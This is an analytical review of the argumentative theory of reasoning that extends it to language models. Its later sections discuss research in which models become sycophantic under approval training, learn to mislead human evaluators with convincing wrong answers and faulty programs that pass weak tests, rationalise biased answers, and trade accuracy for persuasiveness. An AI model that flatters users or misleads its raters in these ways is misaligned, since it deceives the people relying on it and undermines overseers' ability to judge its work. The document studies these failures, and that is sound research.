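Trouche and colleagues suggest that how carefully people judge an argument may depend mainly on whether they agree with its conclusion. Earlier research on logic problems had found that people accept most arguments for conclusions they already believe, whoever makes them, and hardly distinguish the good ones from the bad. They look more closely when they dislike the conclusion. Someone writing an argument normally agrees with it, so she judges it leniently. On this reading, she would be just as lenient with a friend's argument for a view she shares.

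### When nobody can prove the answer

The problems about cards, fruit and Linda all have answers that a patient person can demonstrate. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups have a much more mixed record on other tasks. For questions about perception or general knowledge, Koriat (2012) found that he could reproduce the results of group discussion by adding up members' individual answers, with more weight on the confident ones. A group could therefore get the same results on these questions without exchanging arguments.

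Politics is an even harder test, because people arrive with strong beliefs. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann studied how people judge short arguments on disputed political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal in the United States. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes their three experiments. Participants rated how much they believed each of eight claims and how good the arguments about them were. The good arguments gave statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones repeated the claim in other words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

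Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as whether it was good. The second experiment had the same result even when participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

In the third experiment, the researchers wrote some arguments whose evidence pointed both ways. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

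FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this effect, which has the same first author as the original study, Deans-Browne. All three original experiments used participants from one survey website. The three-to-one ratio would presumably change if the good arguments were better or the bad ones worse.

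This is awkward for the theory's claim that people evaluate arguments objectively. Mercier and Sperber can answer that they expect people to evaluate arguments well mainly when someone is really trying to convince them and they have a reason to care. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), who gave students strong or weak arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam. Students who would have to take the exam responded much more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones. Someone rating a list of political arguments for a survey has less at stake and can't ask the author anything. But many people also read political arguments alone and then move on. If people evaluate arguments well only in conversation, these readers have little protection against bad ones.

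Beliefs can also influence people's judgement without any wish to protect their own side. The theory holds that listeners exercise epistemic vigilance by checking what they hear against what they already believe, so an argument for a surprising conclusion has to be stronger to persuade them. *Reasoning about climate change* experimentally compared this explanation with the idea that people use careful thought to defend a political position, and found no evidence that only the political explanation could account for. Thinking longer about arguments against climate action or climate science had the effects expected if people were comparing the arguments with their beliefs. It had no significant effect for arguments on the other side, perhaps because most participants had heard them before and already knew what they thought.

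### Groups that make things worse

Groups whose members already agree often become more extreme, according to the theory because nobody is there to object. Mercier and Sperber cite studies in which people who disagreed moved closer together after talking. They also cite research showing that the number and strength of the arguments members have for each side predict which way a group will move.

Mercier and Sperber regard debates among people who agree as artificial, because such people wouldn't normally start one. This seems hasty, since their own examples are juries and committees, which make important decisions. People can also swap reasons for a shared opinion without anyone organising a debate. Their explanation for polarisation may well be right, but the conditions that produce it aren't rare.

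Moshman, who ran the 1998 card experiment with Geil, later concluded that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less. He emphasises the group's size and circumstances, and whether its members respect one another and one another's reasons.

In *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, Santibáñez Yáñez (2012) quotes Mercier and Sperber's statement that their theory does not predict that groups will always make better decisions. A theory that allows for both good and bad group decisions might seem impossible to refute. Santibáñez Yáñez also sees a tension in the theory. If reasoning evolved partly to give people good reasons for changing their minds, it is unclear why speakers make so little effort and why audiences so often accept an argument that is merely decent.

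Mercier and Sperber argue that speakers can begin with a weak argument because a listener will object to it. This explanation depends on listeners objecting, because speakers have no need to improve weak arguments if audiences commonly let them pass. The experiments suggest that listeners are most likely to object when they disagree and can check the reasoning, and much less likely otherwise. Still, the theory makes a risky prediction, because a researcher can find out before a discussion whether group members disagree, and then see whether they become more accurate or more extreme.

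### What makes an argument strong?

The claim that people accept strong arguments is empty if "strong" just means "convincing". Arithmetic provides an independent standard for the bat-and-ball problem, but most everyday arguments have no such standard. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, Hahn observes that people exchange arguments to get at the truth in science, in court and in everyday life. If that is the aim, convincing an audience can't be the only measure of an argument's quality.

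Oaksford (2011), in *Putting reasoning and judgement in their proper argumentative place*, makes this complaint in a commentary printed with Mercier and Sperber's article. He agrees with them about what reasoning is for, but says that they need an account of argument strength. He proposes one that he and Hahn published in 2007, based on Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. One way to write the rule is

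odds of the claim after the argument = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The part in brackets, the likelihood ratio, can measure the argument's strength. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is one and the argument doesn't change the odds.

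An argument that logic textbooks call a fallacy can still be a rather good one. An example is the argument that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it has rained. It is a fallacy because something else might have wet the street. But suppose the chance of rain last night was 30 per cent, the street is always wet after rain, and it is wet after one dry night in ten. The odds of rain start at 3 to 7. Seeing the wet street multiplies them by ten, to 30 to 7, a probability of about 81 per cent. The same argument would give no support for rain in a town where a cleaning lorry sprays the street every night, because the street would be wet whether or not it had rained.

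The strength of an argument depends on facts about the world as well as on its logical form. Oaksford says that people can rationally defend using deductive fallacies and weak inductive arguments in the right argumentative context. Mercier and Sperber had already made a similar point about slippery slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster. Such an argument is good to the extent that the first step makes the rest likely. They cite experiments in which such arguments convinced people roughly in proportion to how well founded the arguments were.

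The formula also helps to interpret the political experiments. Suppose two people hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of four. One initially thought the claim was 80 per cent likely to be true, and the other thought it was 20 per cent likely. If both update correctly, the first ends up at 94 per cent and the second at 50. Both multiplied their odds by four, so their remaining disagreement doesn't show that either is biased. Someone with good grounds for thinking a claim false may also reasonably suspect that the evidence for it is mistaken or selective.

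Still, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people to rate the arguments, and the results from their reordered sentences are hard to excuse in this way. The same evidence can't make both a conclusion and its opposite more likely. The simpler explanation is that participants gave higher ratings to the conclusion they liked, though left-leaning and right-leaning participants might have honestly disagreed about which conclusion the evidence supported.

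The Bayesian account gives the theory a standard it needed for judging the strength of arguments, but applying it requires probabilities that are often unknown. People who argue about a policy usually disagree about how likely the evidence would be if the other side were right, and an observer judging which side has the stronger argument must take a position on that too.

### Right answers that come first

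Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people for a first answer under time pressure and then let them think again. People who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time. Accounts of reasoning often describe a different sequence, in which the first intuition is wrong and careful thought then corrects or defends it.

This is a problem for the view that reasoning exists to correct intuition, since in these cases there was nothing to correct. It is less of a problem for Mercier and Sperber, who expect people to keep their first answer and find reasons for it. The second selective-laziness experiment also fits their view. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, 63 per cent of participants were right when they answered quickly, and 57 per cent after writing a justification.

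But if first answers are often right, a person thinking alone who defends hers is often defending a correct answer, and her bias does no harm in those cases. The finding also suggests that the person who convinces a group may have seen the answer at once and worked out the argument only when somebody disagreed.

### From behaviour to evolution

The evidence for the behaviour is fairly good. Moshman and Geil ran their experiment before Mercier and Sperber published the theory, and other laboratories have since found that groups do better than individuals on the same task. The evidence on selective laziness is thinner, because both experiments come from one team that included Mercier and both exclude about half of the participants. The evidence that people evaluate arguments well is strongest for problems with provable answers and weakest for politics.

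None of this shows that reasoning evolved for argument, because an ability can be useful for something it didn't evolve for. People read well, for example, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced an ability to read. Mercier and Sperber base their case on the combination of strengths and weaknesses that their theory predicts.

Other explanations could account for the same combination. Reasoning might have evolved to improve people's knowledge when they reason in groups, with each member searching one side of a question. Or people might learn from their culture how to argue. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2021) traces deductive reasoning to practices of argument, which could have spread by teaching and imitation without any biological adaptation for reasoning. On either account, groups should outperform individuals at the card task, so results from the task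 can't show which explanation is correct.

Tests on language models can't settle which explanation is right either, because models have no ancestors that survived or died out according to how well they argued. But researchers can test whether models behave as people do. They can show a model its own arguments as if another model had written them, then measure how often it rejects them and whether it rejects bad ones more often than good ones. They can also put one model that has the right answer among several that don't, and see which answer the group adopts. If models do behave as people do, researchers will still have to find out which part of the models' training is responsible.

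## What could a model inherit from pretraining on human arguments?

The argument that a model inherits human habits of arguing from pretraining has three premises.

1. When people write, they mostly record reasons meant for others and leave out the inferences behind them.
2. A model that learns to predict this text learns which reasons people attach to which claims.
3. When the model supports an answer of its own, it draws on what it learned and finds reasons on one side, as a person would.

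If all three premises hold, a model should defend its own answers much as people do, even if nobody trains it on approval. But any of these premises could be true without the next one being true.

### What people write down

The first premise is Chuma and colleagues' interpretive conjecture that the written record "over-samples the telling and under-samples the knowing". They connect it with a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people explaining their own judgements often rely on a plausible theory because they can't observe the real cause. So even when people write about how they reached a conclusion, they may be giving reasons they thought of afterwards.

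Nobody has measured how lopsided the record is, and measuring it directly would require counting inferences that people never wrote down. Researchers can at least count kinds of text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large collection of English web pages. They list 416 billion tokens of opinion, which includes reviews and sermons, and 421 billion of advertising and other commercial text. Together these make up about 29 per cent of the total for the nine main categories, though the figure is rough because one page can have several labels. Encyclopedias and other information sites account for 695 billion tokens. Most web text therefore doesn't openly try to persuade, although an encyclopedia article may still give reasons for what it states.

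Text also contains the results of many inferences that nobody explained. The record of a chess game, for example, lists the moves but not the players' reasons for them. A model that learns to predict good moves has to learn something that functions like a player's judgement, even if it never reads an explanation. Models might therefore learn to reach some answers without reading explanations of them, but be able to explain those answers only in phrases taken from human writing.

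The conjecture is weakest on evaluation, because people write that down too. Myntti and colleagues count 314 billion tokens of forum discussion, where users can correct one another. A proof sets out its steps so that a reader can check them. A software project may keep the faulty version of a program alongside the corrected one and the test that exposed the fault. But much evaluation leaves no text, since a reader who finds an argument weak usually stops reading. Nobody knows how much of the corpus is advocacy and how much is evaluation.

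### Predicting both speeches

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that came next. For a text of T tokens, the average loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to T.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it.

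Suppose the training text includes a trial. The prosecutor says, "The evidence shows that this man is guilty." Later the defence lawyer says, "The evidence shows that this man is innocent." The two sentences are identical up to the last word, so the model has to use the rest of the speech to predict it. The table gives the loss on that word, using natural logarithms, for three imaginary models. One gives a probability of 90 per cent to whichever word suits the speaker. Another always gives 90 per cent to "guilty" and 10 per cent to "innocent". The last gives 50 per cent to each.

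| Model | Prosecution speech | Defence speech | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the speaker | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Always favours "guilty" | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |
| Treats both words as equally likely | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Pretraining teaches a model to argue for the side of whichever speaker it is continuing, and penalises it for favouring the same side regardless of speaker. On trial transcripts, for example, a model that always predicts arguments for the prosecution does worse than one that gives both sides' arguments equal probability whoever is speaking. The training loss also doesn't include the verdict, so a speech that persuaded the jury counts no more than one the jury ignored.

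Later in the transcript, the defence lawyer will probably attack the weakest part of the prosecution's case, and a model that can spot that part will predict her speech better. The judge may then weigh the two cases against each other when summing up. So a model can learn to evaluate arguments to some extent from the same loss that trains it to write advocacy. But it has to predict the objection a person would raise, which may not be the best one available.

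When nothing in a prompt identifies the speaker, a well-trained model has to allow for both:

p(text | prompt) = p(prosecution | prompt) × p(text | prompt, prosecution) + p(defence | prompt) × p(text | prompt, defence).

If three quarters of the training speeches that begin like the prompt are prosecution speeches, the model will write a prosecution speech about three times in four, rather than blending both sides into a milder speech every time. Someone who reads only one answer will therefore see one side's case, most likely from the side that wrote more of the training text.

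That could matter a good deal where one publisher dominates. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up to 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, and it cites Waight and colleagues (2026) on how governments' narratives influence models' answers. But this kind of slant would come from who published the most, and it would arise whether or not Mercier and Sperber are right about what reasoning is for.

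The second premise is the safest of the three. A model couldn't write convincing speeches for both lawyers unless it had learned which reasons go with which conclusion.

### Arguing for every option

*Let's Argue Both Sides* tried to use this ability in 2024. It asked nine models, most of them small, to write an argument for and an argument against each possible answer to a question. Each model then ranked the arguments and gave the answer with the strongest case. In a variant, the model stated what would have to be true for each answer to be right, and ranked those assumptions by plausibility. The paper compared both methods with asking the question directly and with asking for step-by-step reasoning.

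Across nine models and nine sets of tasks, arguing beat step-by-step reasoning in 47 of 81 cases. The count seems to include every case where either of the two variants of arguing did better, so it favours arguing. The results also varied a lot by task. On common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 71 per cent when asked directly and 64 per cent when it argued for each option. On a test of rating the quality of arguments, the smallest Gemma model rose from 59 to 81. However, the largest Llama model and the far smaller Qwen2 model have identical scores on that test under all four methods, which looks like a copying error.

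Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gained about 3 percentage points on average over step-by-step reasoning, and the largest gained less than 1. The paper suggests that large models may already know the answers, so arguing adds nothing, or that they may argue so convincingly for wrong options that the right one becomes harder to pick out. If the second explanation is correct, these models had become better at finding reasons without becoming equally good at judging them, which is roughly what Chuma and colleagues mean by a sophist. But the experiment didn't test either explanation. It also didn't vary the models' training text, so it can't show that their skill at arguing came from persuasive human writing.

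### How a model without a side acquires one

The third premise has to explain why a model that pretraining left without a side would defend its own answer. Probably, giving the answer commits the model to a side. A model writes one token at a time, basing each on the text so far. Once it has written that the man is guilty, it has to continue a text that includes that claim, and people who have just stated a conclusion usually go on to support it. The model could then give only reasons that support its answer, without having any interest in winning.

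This also partly answers the objection that a model has no reputation to defend. A pretrained model has no manager to satisfy, unlike Nina after she mispriced the ball. But it learned from text by many people who did have reputations to protect, so it can write as they did.

The objection still has force, because a habit learned by imitation should be easier to switch off than one driven by a wish to save face. The corpus also contains people admitting mistakes, so a prompt that resembles those passages should lead the model to admit one. A person who would lose face by backing down has a reason to hold firm however the question is worded. If models defended their answers just as strongly whatever the prompt, imitation would be a poor explanation.

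Research on models' explanations is consistent with the third premise but doesn't prove it. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) cites studies in which models' explanations of their reasoning didn't match the process they had followed. Chuma and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a model said it had done some arithmetic by the schoolbook method, although researchers had traced a different mechanism inside it. The training corpus contains a lot of schoolbook arithmetic, but it can't have contained a description of how that particular model adds. The case suggests that models reproduce human explanations, but because people write arithmetic textbooks to teach, it isn't evidence that models also pick up a habit of persuasion.

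Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Chuma and colleagues also cite, found that when a bias in the prompt led a model to an answer, the model could justify the answer without mentioning the bias, which is closer to rationalisation. Chuma and colleagues conclude that a model's step-by-step text comes from the same generator as its answer and doesn't check that answer, though they accept that the text helps by keeping intermediate results where the model can use them. The models people use have also gone through later training, so results like these can't show that pretraining is responsible.

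### Imitation without selection

Even a model that imitated human argument perfectly would have acquired the ability through a different process. On Mercier and Sperber's account, natural selection shaped human reasoning through its effects on listeners. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text, without any listener responding to its arguments. Similarly, a model could learn to predict the songs of male birds without any female ever choosing between the songs it produces.

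A corpus may contain more arguments that persuaded people than arguments that failed to, because people quote and repost the ones that impressed them. Developers routinely remove duplicate pages before training, which would weaken this selection effect but not remove it, since people also rewrite good arguments in their own words.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of what changes when training does select for persuasive effect. It describes training models to choose persuasive strategies that worked better. Before the training, more than 70 per cent of the persuasive texts from a LLaMA model relied heavily on argument quality. Afterwards, the models used that strategy less and more often chose fluency and framing, which had proved more effective. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, with one model going from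 66.2 to 66.6 per cent.

If the LLaMA model's original habits came from imitating people, it had mostly learned to give reasons. It moved towards smoother wording and better framing only when it was rewarded for persuading. This counts against the idea that pretraining alone produces a sophist, although the model had probably had other training before the experiment began.

### Training on nothing but persuasion

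Researchers can test the third premise more directly by training a model on extra persuasive text and seeing how it behaves. Chang, Ho and colleagues did this in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. They removed the 280 deceptive arguments from a collection Anthropic published in 2024, which left about a thousand truthful arguments on harmless topics. They then fine-tuned the model to answer each claim with an argument for it.

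They tested the result by simulating users who doubted a claim. The Qwen model had no instructions to persuade these users, and another language model judged whether it tried to persuade them that the claim was true. The table shows how often it tried.

| Type of claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
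| Controversial topics | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

One simulated user said that fresh juice tastes no better than bottled. The original model discussed the merits of both, while the fine-tuned model replied that the taste of fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". A model can evidently learn to take a side from truthful arguments and then take sides on topics its training never covered, including some where the side it takes is false.

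The experiment used one model and one set of arguments, with no human check on the judge. It also had no comparison model fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral text. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training, which might explain part of the rise on conspiracy theories. The scoring could also have understated the effect, because it missed attempts to argue a user out of a claim.

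In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model's arguments persuade people. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy web pages, because it would otherwise have refused some requests to be more persuasive. They then fine-tuned it on the Anthropic arguments, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. The 835 participants, all in the United States, stated their views on ten political questions before and after reading a text about each one.

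Participants who read texts from the conspiracy-trained model shifted by an average of 0.103 on the researchers' scale. After the extra training on arguments, the shift was 0.178, a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Further training on pairs of arguments that had moved readers by different amounts raised the shift only to 0.185, a gain that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

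Oddly, texts from GPT-4 in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues persuaded readers no more than a neutral text did, although they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 was highly persuasive. They did not preregister their analysis, and the data violated several assumptions of the statistical test they had planned. The result also comes from a model that had just been given a large number of conspiracy theories.

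Both experiments used the same collection of arguments, so they are not independent evidence about persuasive text in general. The collection came from a comparison between Claude and human persuaders, so it isn't a pure sample of human argument. Both experiments also trained a finished model on concentrated advocacy, in which claims were paired with arguments for them, whereas pretraining text mixes advocacy with replies to it. The results show that a model can acquire a habit of persuading by predicting persuasive text, but they don't show that it acquires one from ordinary pretraining text.

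Myntti and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on up to 100 billion tokens of a single type of web page, and scored them on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on advertising was among the three weakest. The model trained on opinion pieces came fourth out of twelve on average, and adding opinion pieces to a mixture of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably. Training on opinion pieces evidently doesn't stop a model from learning to answer questions correctly. But the study didn't look at whether the opinion-trained model argued more one-sidedly than the others.

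Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best test the inheritance argument. Researchers would train two models from scratch on the same amount of text, one with human arguments and one without, and compare how each defends its own answers. They could also train a model on arguments with the rebuttals removed, to test whether text that evaluates arguments makes any difference.

### Before and after tuning

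Researchers can compare base models with their tuned versions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and loss aversion. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions and responses that developers had used to tune them. They tuned each model on both sets and repeated every combination with three random starting points.

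Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from tuning. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no real grouping. It was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by tuning data. Even the pretraining grouping is loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

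The scores before tuning complicate this result. One of the biases was belief bias, the tendency, also found in people, to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias, the scores were:

| | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

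The base models showed almost no belief bias, but the tuned ones showed a lot. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which tuning then brings out. Chuma and colleagues similarly propose that tuning changes how a model's stored material is read but not the material itself. Alternatively, because base models follow instructions poorly, their answers may have been too erratic to reveal a bias that was already there.

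Whichever explanation is right, the study can't show what in pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and Itzhak and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the content of the corpus, how developers filtered it or something more technical. Their results make it reasonable to look for the origins of a tuned model's biases in pretraining, but don't connect those biases to human argument. The base models also scored near zero, so whatever pretraining contributed became visible only after a later stage of training.

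## Does training on human approval select for persuasion?

In approval training, unlike pretraining, a rater reads the model's answers, and her preferences change how it answers later. This makes it the stage of training that most resembles how listeners shaped human reasoning on Mercier and Sperber's account. But a rater can also prefer an answer for reasons other than its persuasiveness.

### From comparisons to scores

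Developers usually turn raters' choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and relates two answers' scores to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is 50 per cent. If raters prefer answer 1 three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and r₁ is about 1.1 higher than r₂ because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The scores reflect how often raters prefer an answer, whatever their reasons.

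Suppose Nina tells a chatbot that she thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and raters compare a reply that agrees with her to one that corrects her. If they prefer the agreeable reply 60 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and the agreeable reply's score is about 0.41 higher.

The developer then trains the language model to earn higher scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

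old probability × e^(βr).

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In Nina's case, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 1.5^β. If the model originally agreed with her half the time and β is 5, the odds rise to 7.6 to 1, so the raters' mild preference becomes a strong tendency in the model, which now agrees 88 per cent of the time. If the model had originally agreed with her once in 100 times, the same training would raise that to only about 7 in 100. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes.

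### More right answers or more convincing mistakes

A simpler calculation shows why raters' approval is an ambiguous signal. Let q be the share of a model's answers that are right. Raters approve of right answers with probability a and of wrong ones with probability b. The share of answers they approve of is then

approval = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose the model is right 60 per cent of the time, and raters approve of 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. The table compares two ways for the model to raise its approval rate.

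| | Right answers (q) | Approval of right answers (a) | Approval of wrong answers (b) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Model makes fewer mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Model makes its mistakes more convincing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

Both changes earn the same reward, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell which has happened.

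Each path also tends to reinforce itself. An extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by a − b points, and an extra point of b raises it by 1 − q. Both gains start at 0.4. Once the model's mistakes have become convincing, another point of accuracy adds only 0.1, while another point of b still adds 0.4. If the model has become accurate instead, another point of accuracy still adds 0.4, but another point of b adds only 0.1 because the model makes few mistakes.

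The path a model takes depends partly on which is easier to learn, so the formula alone can't predict it. Being right may be easier to learn on simple arithmetic, while sounding right may be easier on a hard historical question. The path also depends on the raters. If they approved of only 10 per cent of wrong answers, accuracy would be worth twice as much as at the start.

Hiring more raters doesn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. Developers often judge the quality of ratings by whether raters agree, which would miss a mistake that all the raters make.

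### Agreeing with the user

When a user has already stated a view, a model can win approval by agreeing rather than persuading. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that several commercial assistants did this. In existing comparisons, they also found, as Shapira and colleagues report, that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

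This suggested where sycophancy came from but didn't show how training turned the raters' preference into the model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues tested that step more directly. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score.

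They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy less common on most questions, where the reward favoured correction, but more common on the rest, where it favoured agreement. A model that had gone through full approval training was still more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

Even if most raters prefer agreement, the reward may not favour it, because the strength of their preferences also counts. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer by 60 per cent to 40 in nine of ten comparisons, but reject it 99 times out of 100 in the tenth. The average log-odds then favour correction. A few blatantly flattering answers that almost everyone rejects can therefore outweigh many that raters mildly prefer.

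Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. Raters may like a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and favor a reply that matches it. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when chatbot users give feedback. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

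Sycophancy pushes a model towards whatever each user thinks, while the slant it can pick up from state media in its training text pushes it towards the same position for everyone. A reward model can learn to reward agreement even if the comparisons include equal numbers of users on both sides of a dispute.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes that people would find convincing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One version used a general reward model based on the preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. Another used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about these stories. They also trained a separate model to write programs, rewarding it when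 its program passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers about stories and ten students to evaluate the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they were right.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
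| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The last row corresponds to b in the formula, which rose sharply while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because they had used training methods they considered ordinary.

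Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the methods were ordinary. They found in the code that the reward models were never given the stories. The language model received only the opening of each one, because the program cut the text off after about 480 tokens and the average story has about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

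A model in this position can hardly become more accurate, and a reward model that hasn't seen the story can't detect any improvement. In the formula, a and b become equal for arguments that sound equally good, so accuracy brings no extra reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer version of Llama and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but again hid the stories from the reward model and cut them short for the language model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why accuracy didn't improve in the original setup. The older model, or the different way of prompting it, may explain why accuracy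 fell.

Chandna and colleagues say the first author of the original study replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. They answer that those judges had other aids the reward model lacked. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the program had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain that model.

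Given this criticism, the original figures are weak evidence of how much normal approval training misleads people, but the two studies together help show when it might. Training produced confident arguments for guesses when the story was hidden, whereas a reward based on ordinary human preferences made the model much more accurate when the story was available. Developers can't always supply the equivalent of the full story, because on many questions the rater doesn't know the answer and has no document that contains it.

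Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in commercial systems, although in those cases developers optimised for feedback from users rather than hired annotators. Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worst in that situation.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Approval differs from persuasion, since a person may enjoy a reply that leaves their beliefs unchanged, or change their mind because of one they dislike. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when models are rewarded for changing beliefs. 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them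 with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

The researchers used data from 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, a language model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one. In a separate condition, the researchers fine-tuned the language model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effect of each method on two Llama models, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

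| | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Imitating successful persuaders made the models more accurate but not reliably more persuasive, while selecting replies for their effect made them more persuasive but less accurate. This supports the distinction between learning to predict arguments and learning from listeners' reactions. The GPT-4o comparison shows that a developer's later training can change a model's persuasiveness by more than selecting replies did. But OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so the comparison can't show that approval training was responsible. On models that their developers had already trained extensively,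 selection by the reward model added only 0.63 points on average.

The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them eight instructions, and the most effective was to focus on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the models to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction.

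Across all conversations, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the models made more claims. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of facts it can state reliably.

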